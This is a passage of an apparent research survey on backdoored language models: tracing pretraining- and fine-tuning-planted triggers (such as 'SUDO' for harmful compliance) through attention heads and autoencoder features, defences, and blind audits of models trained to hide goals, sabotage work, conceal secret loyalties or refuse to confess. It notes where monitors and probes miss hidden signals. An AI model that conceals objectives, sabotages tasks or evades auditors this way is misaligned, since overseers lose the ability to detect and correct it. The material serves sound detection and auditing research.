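Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether a trigger relies on heads of its own or on heads the model already uses to choose a language. They took 1,000 English passages and added either a real trigger or one of ten invented Latin phrases that matched the real trigger word for word in token count. For each head, they replaced its output on a fake trigger with its average output on the real one, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct first token of the French or German continuation. The ten heads with the largest effects were the "trigger heads".

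They then looked for heads that carry the output language when there is no trigger. This time they compared a passage that began in French with the same passage beginning in English, and patched from the first into the second. To compare the two lists of ten, they used the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J = \frac{n_{\text{shared}}}{20 - n_{\text{shared}}}$$

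The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, so the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would average below 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Many of the same language heads appeared for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so these heads were not a by-product of the poisoning.

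Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers hijack existing language components. The overlap alone does not show how much the backdoor depends on the shared heads, so they also removed those heads. This made the models worse at predicting German, both after a trigger and after ordinary German text. Removing the shared heads for French had almost no effect in the two larger models. They suspect that Gaperon has backup routes for French because it trained on so much French text. An auditor who disabled the most suspicious heads could therefore leave a backdoor working, or damage a normal ability along with the backdoor.

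Lasnier and colleagues also patched whole layers at the trigger's positions. Information about the trigger usually came together at its last token, within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the heads with the largest effects were mostly in the upper third of the layers.

### Many weak heads and a hidden signal

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail, using 100 prompts with five noise samples each. The trigger's three words make nine tokens. Between layers 3 and 7, attention moves information from these tokens to the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

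The researchers restored each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. No head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the best ten together recovered 20% to 25%. When they shuffled the nine tokens, every head's effect was close to zero, so the heads were responding to the sequence and not just to the presence of unusual tokens.

Word order mattered much less. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six word orders, including the original, and 70% of the time with the words reversed. With all nine tokens scrambled, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts. The heads seem to assemble tokens into words first, then collect the words in almost any order.

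After layer 7, the signal stayed at the last position but did not look like French. The researchers trained linear probes to tell French from English at each layer, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French throughout the model, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, even though the model was about to write French. Yet disrupting the last position at any of these layers stopped the switch to French. The MLP in the last layer turned the signal into French words, and restoring this MLP alone recovered about 62% of the effect.

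The paper describes the hidden signal as orthogonal, or at right angles, to the direction that separates French from English. The evidence for this is weak because that direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, as the researchers point out. In practice, the probe result means that a monitor looking for signs of French in the middle of the model would miss this trigger.

Disrupting the last position removes the backdoor's effect almost completely, but it is not a practical repair. That position also carries everything else the model needs to predict its next word, so the output can become nonsense.

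### Do the two accounts conflict?

Lasnier and colleagues found a few prominent heads, whereas the more detailed study found only weak ones, mostly because the researchers looked in different places. The detailed study measured single heads only in layers 3 to 6, which contain 128 of the model's 1,024 heads. Lasnier and colleagues scanned the whole model, and their most prominent heads were in later layers. The early heads could recognise the trigger, while the later ones help turn the resulting signal into a choice of language.

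In another experiment that fits this division, the researchers blocked attention to the trigger's tokens at different depths. Blocking it in all layers prevented the switch, but blocking it only in late layers had no effect. As they extended the block back towards earlier layers, the trigger gradually weakened until the block reached layer 17. The late heads therefore probably work with information that earlier heads have gathered.

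Layer 17 appears in both studies. It contains one of Lasnier and colleagues' prominent trigger heads. In the other study, restoring all of the layer's attention recovered 22% of the effect, more than any component except the last MLP. But the amount recovered varied widely between prompts, and blanking the layer's attention output did not reliably stop the switch.

The two studies' findings on layers 27 and 30 are harder to reconcile. Lasnier and colleagues found three prominent shared heads there, but the detailed study attributes about 84% of the effect to layer 17's attention and the last MLP, which leaves little for other components. The discrepancy may arise because a head can rank in the top ten with a small effect, and because the studies used different controls and measures of French. Restoring every head in all 32 layers and reporting the recovery for each could help check this.

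### Features that detect and features that control

Single heads may be poor units for describing a signal spread over many of them. *LLM Forensics* instead looked for the trigger in the features of sparse autoencoders trained on three kinds of activation in the two smaller Gaperon models: attention layer outputs, MLP layer outputs, and the residual stream.

To find features specific to the trigger, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation prompts and 100,000 samples of pretraining text. The translation prompts helped to exclude features that merely respond to a change of language. They ranked features by the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of a feature's activations that occur on triggers, with recall *R*, the share of triggers that activate it:

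$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A score of 1 means the feature activates on every trigger and on nothing else. The researchers then tested up to ten of the best features. They switched the features off on triggered prompts to see if the model stayed in English, and they added single features to ordinary prompts to see if the model changed language. Each test used 100 prompts. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model.

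| Source of the features | Best F1 | Triggered French removed | Triggered German removed | French induced without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2 points | 1 point | 2% |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2 points | 4 points | 2% |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 92 points | 89% |

All three sources had features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave much control. In the best French case, switching off the selected features reduced the share of French replies from 82% to 3%. No residual feature at this layer made the model write German without the trigger, probably because German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text.

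This result is weaker evidence against attention features than it appears. The residual stream at layer 15 includes the signal that attention gathered in layers 3 to 7, while the attention output there contains only what that layer adds. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers tested attention features only at layers 15 and 26. They did not test layer 17 or the layers where attention assembles the trigger, and attention features in those layers might give more control.

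The features that matter also change with depth. In the last layer's residual stream, the features most associated with the trigger were closely linked to French words, but switching them off left the backdoor intact. They apparently reflected a result that earlier layers had already computed.

The researchers had also added triggers to the autoencoders' training text, raising their share from about 0.02% of the examples to 1%. An auditor who does not know the trigger could not do that, so the researchers repeated the work with all triggers removed from this text. The autoencoders still learned features that distinguished triggered prompts at layer 15, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. An autoencoder can therefore represent some effects of a trigger that was absent from its training text. Two residual features could also make the model write French or German on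 over 90% of ordinary prompts.

However, these autoencoders reconstructed the triggered activations badly. Inserting their output, even with no features removed, reduced the trigger's success rate to 16% for French and to zero for German, so the researchers could not test the effect of removing a feature. At layer 26, where the reconstructions preserved the backdoor, removing features lowered the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. The researchers call this an approximation of a blind audit, but they used the trigger to rank and choose the features, which a real blind auditor could not do.

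They also tried Apertus, another openly released model family, but its trigger did not work reliably in early tests. Its pretraining text included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, that were meant to make the model reply in German. The researchers think these were too few, which is consistent with Souly and colleagues' failed attack with 100 poisoned documents. Training on poisoned data therefore does not guarantee a backdoor, so a search that finds none in such a model may be correct.

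### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Other groups have traced backdoors that they or others added to finished models. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

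- A sentence made the model label world news as sport.
- "Current year: 2024" made it refuse every request.
- "SUDO" made it comply with harmful requests.

They first trained small classifiers, called probes, on the residual stream at the last position of a prompt. From layer 1 onwards, the probes distinguished triggered from ordinary prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers, and from about layer 17 onwards, probes worked well across all the deeper layers. Unlike the language probes in the Gaperon study, these probes were trained on triggered examples.

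To find the heads responsible, the researchers then averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, inserted that average into runs without the trigger, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's output became. They report that removing about 3% of all heads, chosen this way, reduced the attack success rate by over 90%. They also summed the chosen heads' average outputs to make a "backdoor vector". Adding it to the residual stream at one point could raise the success rate to nearly 100% without the trigger, and subtracting it could lower the rate on triggered prompts to 0.39%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, repeats the main claims in its abstract.

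The 3% figure does not hold for every backdoor. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, lists the original results for the backdoor that makes the model refuse every request. With 32 heads removed, just over 3% of the 1,024 in Llama-2-7B, the backdoor still worked on 91% of triggered prompts in Qwen and 70% in Llama-2. On new prompts, the replication's rates were 74% and 65%.

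Those rates count only the exact sentence the backdoor was meant to produce. With 32 heads removed, Llama-2 often wrote "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" and still refused to help. In the replication, the backdoor worked about 99% of the time when every refusal counted.

The backdoor vector had the same problem. By the original measure, subtracting it at the best layer removed 95% of the backdoor in Llama-2. The replication used a language model to judge whether each answer was good, and compared the share of good answers with what the model achieved on prompts without a trigger:

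$$\text{remaining effect} = 1 - \frac{\text{good answers after the repair}}{\text{good answers expected}} = 1 - \frac{30.5\%}{65.6\%} \approx 54\%$$

By this measure, the vector had removed only 46% of the effect. For Qwen, the figure fell from 75% to 28%. Removing only two heads also made Qwen worse on ordinary prompts, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. The heads clearly influence the backdoor, but they aren't a separate mechanism that could be removed.

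In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects from single heads. They took one head at a time and spread its attention equally over all the positions it could attend to. This removes the head's preference for particular positions but leaves its OV circuit intact, so it directly tests whether the head's attention pattern matters.

Lin and colleagues applied this to a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that began its answers with "Aha" after the phrase "Current year 2024". In the most important layers, flattening the attention of any one head reduced attack success by 40% to 43%. They also planted two new backdoors in the model, where the reductions were 38% to 60%. After that, flattening one head reduced the success of the original trigger by 72% to 99%.

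These percentages cannot be separate shares of the effect, because three heads at 40% would add up to more than 100%. Each head might be necessary, or flattening one might disturb the whole layer. The second explanation seems more likely for the original trigger, because heads in one layer usually do different things and so probably would not all matter equally. Lin and colleagues do not report how the same change affects ordinary prompts, and they would count any disturbance that changed the first word of the answer as a success.

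General damage is a less convincing explanation for their other example, a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer harmful requests when a prompt contains "CalatheaOrnata". The attack counted as successful whenever the reply lacked a standard refusal phrase, so even garbled text would have counted as a success. Flattening one head in layer 5 or 11 still cut success by an average of 97%, apparently because the model went back to refusing. In the other three layers listed, the cut was 19% to 28%.

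### Does the way of planting matter?

Gaperon's triggers entered during pretraining and involve many heads, each with a weak effect. The largest effects from single heads come from backdoors added to finished models. Overall, however, the results do not fit a pattern in which pretraining spreads a backdoor across many heads and fine-tuning concentrates it in a few.

| Model and backdoor | How researchers planted it | Test | Result |
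|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-8B, switch to French | Pretraining | Restored one head in layers 3–6 | At most about 3% recovered |
| Llama-2-7B, refuses everything | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Removed 32 heads | Still worked on 70% of prompts |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refuses everything | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Removed 32 heads | Still worked on 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, begins with "Aha" | Fine-tuning | Flattened one head's attention | Success fell by 40–43% |
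| Llama-2-7B, answers harmful requests | Reinforcement learning | Flattened one head in layer 5 or 11 | Success fell by 97% on average |

The two Qwen results are the most revealing because both groups fine-tuned the same base model with almost the same trigger phrase. Removing 32 heads barely affected one backdoor, while flattening one head cut the success of the other by two fifths. The stage of training cannot explain that difference. The fine-tuned backdoors that Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer studied also involved two dozen or more heads, so a fine-tuned backdoor can be spread across many heads.

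Differences in measurement could produce much of the contrast. Restoring a single head understates its importance if it works only together with others, as the example with two heads showed. Attack success also depends on a threshold, because each prompt counts as either a success or a failure. In Gaperon, the trigger gives French a typical lead of 5.5. Removing a head worth 3% of the effect would leave a lead of about 5.3, and the model would still write French. If another backdoor won by only 0.1 on many prompts, removing a head that contributed the same amount could make it fail on all of them. A large fall in attack success may therefore be due more to a narrow lead than to an important head.

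The triggers and behaviours differ as well. Gaperon has to assemble nine tokens in the right order, which may take more heads than recognising one word. None of these studies makes a fair comparison, which would require planting the same trigger and behaviour in copies of one model, once during pretraining and once by fine-tuning, and then restoring and removing every head in both.

If many backdoors resemble the one in Gaperon, explaining one head's attention will reveal little. QK attribution could perfectly explain any single head in layers 3 to 6 and still account for only about 3% of the French trigger's effect. An auditor would have to notice that ten or more heads, each contributing a little, were attending to parts of the same phrase.

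### What an auditor without the trigger can use

Every tracing method in these studies starts with a known trigger. Lasnier and colleagues modelled their fake phrases on the real triggers, the detailed Gaperon study added noise at exactly the trigger's positions, and Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output over prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor without the trigger has no triggered run to patch from and cannot tell which of a thousand heads matter. The studies show what a backdoor may look like inside a model, but none tests whether an auditor could recognise one.

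Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring heads already known to control a behaviour, since a trigger may have to act through them. The auditor does not need to know the trigger, but she must guess which behaviour to watch. She would also need to distinguish heads activated by a trigger from heads working normally, because ordinary French text activates many of the same heads as the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing heads.

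Locphylax, the defence in *Backdoor Collapse*, tries to remove backdoors without looking for their triggers. The defender plants two known backdoors in the suspect model and trains the model to represent both similarly in its last layer. Lin and colleagues found that unknown backdoors then tend to take on a similar representation and produce the defender's chosen reply. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the planted triggers appear, which largely removes the unknown backdoor too. The average attack success rate fell to about 4%, though a trigger based on sentence structure still worked 23% of the time. The method can repair a model without revealing whether it had a hidden trigger or what that trigger was.

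## Blind audits of models with planted hidden behaviours

In a blind audit, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model, and a second group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The first group then checks the second group's answer. The studies that traced triggers through attention heads could not test whether auditors can find an unknown trigger, because the researchers knew the trigger before they began. Most blind audits so far have looked for hidden goals and habits, and few of the planted behaviours work like a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

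### The first auditing game

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study a model with a hidden goal. The model came from an auditing game run by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a red team built the model and four blue teams investigated it (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025).

The fictional documents in the model's training text described 52 biases of reward models. The red team trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why it did so. They left the other five out of this training, but the model exploited those too. According to the documents, reward models give high scores to all 52 behaviours, which otherwise have nothing in common. The red team therefore concluded that the model was seeking high scores from reward models in general.

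Three blue teams received a representative sample of the training data along with the model, while a fourth got no training data. After a period of open investigation, the red team told each blue team about one of the 52 behaviours. The teams had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with training data gave the right cause and identified the 52 behaviours, but the fourth team failed.

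The winners all found the small set of documents about the biases, which let them read the full list or ask the model for all its information on the subject. The teams had picked up clues by cataloguing the model's odd replies and asking it to rate its own character. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of a hidden scratchpad for the model to continue, and it sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

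The best-performing team found the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One feature was most active on the documents about reward-model biases.

Anthropic later found that semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, retrieved the same documents equally well when given the same sentence. The autoencoder's result can therefore be explained without assuming that it extracted knowledge the model was hiding. The autoencoder was more useful when the researchers started from a symptom, such as an omelette recipe that oddly contains chocolate. Searching the training data for such a recipe just returns more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote one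 included features for the reward-model biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

The game does not show how much of the team's success came from autoencoders and how much from training data, because the team recognised the feature by reading the training documents that activated it. The evidence that data access was essential comes from one team, and the teams' access to the model also varied. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. It also notes that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

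### Agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can repeat it with no memory of earlier attempts. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for an investigator agent, a language model that audits another model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools.

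In the game that the human teams had played, a single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to settle on an early idea and stop looking for others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning, which matches the human teams' experience. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

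A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each target without clues about what to look for. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

### Petri and the overt saboteurs

Anthropic released a tool of this second kind in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an audit that works entirely through conversation:

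1. A researcher writes seed instructions, which are short descriptions of situations to test. In one, a hospital's AI system discovers that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments.
2. For each instruction, an auditor model invents the details, simulates files and other tools, and talks to the target over many turns. It can return to an earlier point and try something else.
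3. A judge model scores each transcript, by default on 36 dimensions such as deception and self-preservation.

Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions, built obviously artificial situations or gave up after one refusal. Anthropic reduced these problems but did not fully solve them. The auditor is also weak at inventing strategies and works best with specific instructions, so Petri is most likely to find behaviour that somebody has already thought to describe. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to stop models noticing that they are being tested. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that an independent nonprofit took over Petri's development in May 2026.

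*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes another blind game, in which researchers at Anthropic tested their internal version of Petri. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two benign versions and ran Petri on all five, using about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

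Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. For the other two, the judge had correctly flagged individual transcripts, including some where the model stated its intention to sabotage. But those transcripts were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. The benign models were erratic too, so the averages did not distinguish them from these two saboteurs. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

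The game shows that an audit can collect clear evidence and still miss it in the summary. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide, so the game does not show that the same audit would catch one trained to hide.

### AuditBench's 56 models

A game with one hidden goal can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the situation. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everybody else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy.

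Each behaviour was planted in two ways. The transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The document-trained models learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

The models often confessed to their planted behaviours when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. An automated attacker provoked confessions, and another language model rewrote the replies to remove them. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten replies for half of the models and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions, for the other half. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession gave 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that before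 this training, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained ones on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model in each configuration, for a total of 896 audits per configuration. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an auditor with such a list in practice might have to rule out nine false suspicions.

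| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Prefilling | The agent writes the start of the target's reply |
| User sampling | The target writes a message as if it were the user |
| Text completion | The target continues raw text, with no chat format |
| Petri | The agent reads the 50 most suspicious transcripts from an earlier Petri run |
| Steering (two versions) | Adds a vector to the target's activations, to make it more honest or more likely to confess |
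| Sparse autoencoder | Lists features active on 50 general prompts |
| Logit lens | Shows which words the activations at a middle layer already favour |
| Activation oracle | Describes activations in ordinary language |
| Scaffolded versions of the first three | Another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the replies |

Scaffolding here means software that does part of the agent's work. With ordinary prefilling, the agent must think of every opening itself, but with scaffolding it can give a hint such as "policy questions" and get back a hundred replies at once.

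### Activation oracles

The activation oracle is the newest of these tools. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt, records vectors from its residual stream, and puts them into the oracle's prompt along with a question such as "What is the model's goal?" The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each vector. If *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and *v* is the vector from the suspect model, the new activation is

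$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The added vector has the direction of *v* and the length of *h*, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. The examples were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded position. The training used activations only from the original model, so an auditor who has that model can prepare an oracle without knowing what someone planted in a fine-tuned copy.

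In one test, the suspect models hinted at a secret word but never used it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, the models followed hidden instructions without revealing them, and the oracle's success rate was 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. For one of the three kinds of secret in the study, a black-box method did better than the oracle.

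An oracle can also give confident answers that are wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented details and vague answers among the main problems. A third problem is that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor learns nothing she couldn't have learned by reading the text.

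Bauer and colleagues raised their overall score, adjusted for guessing, from 0.24 to 0.44 by using better training data, activations from several layers and a stronger injected signal. Repeating the question also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94% were right, but only 19% of the cases remained. They expect natural language autoencoders, which also turn activations into text, to provide a better basis for training oracles.

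### Which tools helped

With ordinary chat alone, AuditBench's agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of audits. Scaffolded black-box tools raised this the most.

| Extra tool | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
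| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The best tool leads because of its results on the document-trained models, where it succeeded in 87% of audits after supervised fine-tuning and 83% after KTO. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, and the four groups are equal in size, so it averaged only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. The difference is probably because continuing raw text resembles what the document-trained models did in training. In a real audit, the auditor can't assume that the model was trained on such documents.

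White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest group, the document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning. The average success rate there was 46.9% with these tools, compared with 40.2% for the default agent. On transcript-trained models with the same fine-tuning, the success rate was about 34% with or without them. On the models with KTO, white-box tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

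The averages hide a large difference between tools. On the easiest group, honesty steering scored 11 points below the default, or about 29%. The average for the other four white-box tools was therefore

$$\frac{5 \times 46.9\% - 29.2\%}{4} \approx 51\%$$

Reading the model's internals, or steering it towards confession, gave a larger gain on this group than the published average, but was still far less effective than scaffolded text completion. The researchers had tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, all of them trained against confession with supervised fine-tuning, so tuning may explain part of the gain on the easier groups.

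One model expresses scepticism about regulating AI, but only when it discusses specific legislation. In the document-trained version with supervised fine-tuning, the default agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With an autoencoder, it found the behaviour in eight, because the tool listed features for AI governance and regulation and the agent then asked about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. This model was among the 12 used for tuning.

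The model that praises Anthropic researchers is closer to a backdoor, because its behaviour depends on a fact about the user. White-box tools did not help. Scaffolded user sampling, which has the target write the user's messages, found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with supervised fine-tuning. The target invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It is surprising that the transcript-trained model invented such users, since the training that planted the behaviour covered only the assistant's messages. Microsoft's scanner gets candidate triggers in much the same way, from text the model generates.

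The white-box tools were at a disadvantage in this case because the autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools gave readings only from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, and the agent could not apply them to its own conversations. If none of those prompts mentioned working at Anthropic, the activations may have contained little sign of the behaviour. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of using the tools than against the methods themselves.

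### Why evidence did not become answers

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by checking whether its output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with this ordinary version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that scaffolded text completion reliably exposed. Agents also used prefilling poorly, giving the target an opening it would probably have written anyway.

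Tools could also distract agents from what they would otherwise have done well. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as the default agent. Half of these agents used their questions to follow up Petri's themes, such as self-preservation, which had little to do with the planted behaviours. The summaries helped with one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, which agents found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But agents found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs instead of 60. Honesty steering distracted agents in a different way, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

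Agents sometimes failed to reach the right hypothesis even when they had relevant evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents took this for sycophancy.

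A stronger agent might close some of this gap. Sheshadri and colleagues used one fairly small investigator model and think the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. Their results therefore depend on both the tool and the agent using it. A person with the same list of features might have recognised the cheating programmer.

### Secret loyalties at five levels of knowledge

How much an auditor knows in advance can matter more than which tool they use. Lamerton and Roger tested this with five levels of prior knowledge in their audits of models secretly loyal to one politician. At each level, they used five text-only techniques and ran Petri separately.

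| The auditor knows | Highest rate for a text-only technique | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Like an untrained model |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Like an untrained model |
| 3. The above, and when the loyalty activates | 0% | Like an untrained model |
| 4. Level 2, and the politician's name | 17% | Little different from an untrained model |
| 5. All of this | Not an audit in the usual sense | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits |

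Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits on each model at level 5, where the auditor had full knowledge, and saw loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of them for the three model sizes. These results were inconclusive because the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its audits before any loyalty training. Extreme prompts can make an ordinary model appear to take sides.

A comparison with other politicians works better. In a text-only test of the 7-billion-parameter model at level 5, the auditors succeeded 18% of the time with the right name and 4% to 8% with four other names. An auditor could in principle test every plausible beneficiary this way, but with 100 names, 20 possible conditions and 20 audits for each combination, she would need 40,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive unless she can narrow the list first.

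Training data was again the better lead. When poisoned conversations made up 12.5% of the data, a language model gave its highest rating for concern to seven of 100 randomly chosen conversations, and five of those were poisoned. When they made up about 3%, it gave that rating to three, one of which was poisoned, and a single poisoned conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

Lamerton and Roger used no white-box methods, but they suggest that others try them on the same models, because linear probes had worked on sleeper agents. An auditor would still have to run such a probe on a conversation that activates the loyalty, and no audit at the first three levels brought out the loyal behaviour.

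### Audits without an attention tool

None of AuditBench's 13 configurations includes a tool that explains attention patterns. The autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle each read activations at one layer, after earlier attention heads have moved information between positions. They can help an auditor see what information has reached a position, but not which head moved it there or why that head attended where it did.

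*Distill to Detect* (2026) used Petri and AuditBench's investigator to look for planted preferences, such as a liking for owls. The auditors knew to look for a preference but didn't know its subject, and they had 30 sessions on each model. A report counted only if it named the exact preference. These auditors don't explain attention either.

AuditBench's results are therefore no evidence for or against a tool that explains attention. The model that praises Anthropic researchers would be a good test case, because attention has to carry the user's affiliation to the reply. An auditor could compare conversations in which the user mentions Anthropic or another company, and check whether the attention scores point to the company's name. Contrastive covariances would suit this comparison of matched prompts.

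An agent would still have to think of mentioning Anthropic, which was the step the default agent found hardest. After that, a few ordinary questions could reveal the pattern. A tool for explaining attention would also have to give results an agent can use. QK attribution can split one attention score into thousands of terms, and agents already had trouble with filtered lists of features.

### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

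Researchers plant behaviours so that they know the right answer when they score an audit. Planting can leave traces that a naturally arising behaviour would not. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that develops gradually over a long and varied training run may be spread more widely and be harder to find.

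Mixing in ordinary text can reduce these traces. General conversation made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for some of the secret-keeping models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, and 50% for AuditBench's transcript-trained models. The large differences between AuditBench's four groups show how much the way a behaviour is planted affects an audit, even when the behaviour is the same. On the hardest group, transcript-trained models with KTO, the success rate averaged 22%, and no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group, if any, is most like a model that has learned to hide something by itself.

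Marks and colleagues' model is closer to a natural case in that it exploited the five held-back biases through generalisation, since the red team did not train it on them directly. However, its training data contained documents that explained the whole objective, which makes it less natural.

Artificial planting is a fair imitation of a deliberate attack, because an attacker who plants a backdoor also fine-tunes the model or poisons its data. The main difference is in what triggers the behaviour. Most behaviours in AuditBench appear when a conversation turns to a broad topic, and an agent can reach many topics by asking varied questions. Those questions would almost never contain a random five-token trigger, so success on AuditBench does not imply that the same agent could find a backdoor that uses one.

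A mistake in the KTO data also gave some AuditBench models a fault that nobody had planted. About 11% of the training pairs used a user's message where an assistant's reply belonged, and some of the trained models then finished a reply and went on to invent the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this later by having a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanted behaviour. The fault appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The fault was easy to find because it was visible in ordinary replies. The same scan would probably miss an accidental behaviour that appeared only in situations the agents had never tried.

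## Audits of models that companies release

A company auditing a model before release has no list of planted behaviours to check the results against. The auditors don't know whether there is anything to find, and they need separate evidence for whatever they do find. Anthropic has described in some detail how it audited Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Much of the work used a tool that turns activations into readable text.

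### Turning activations into text

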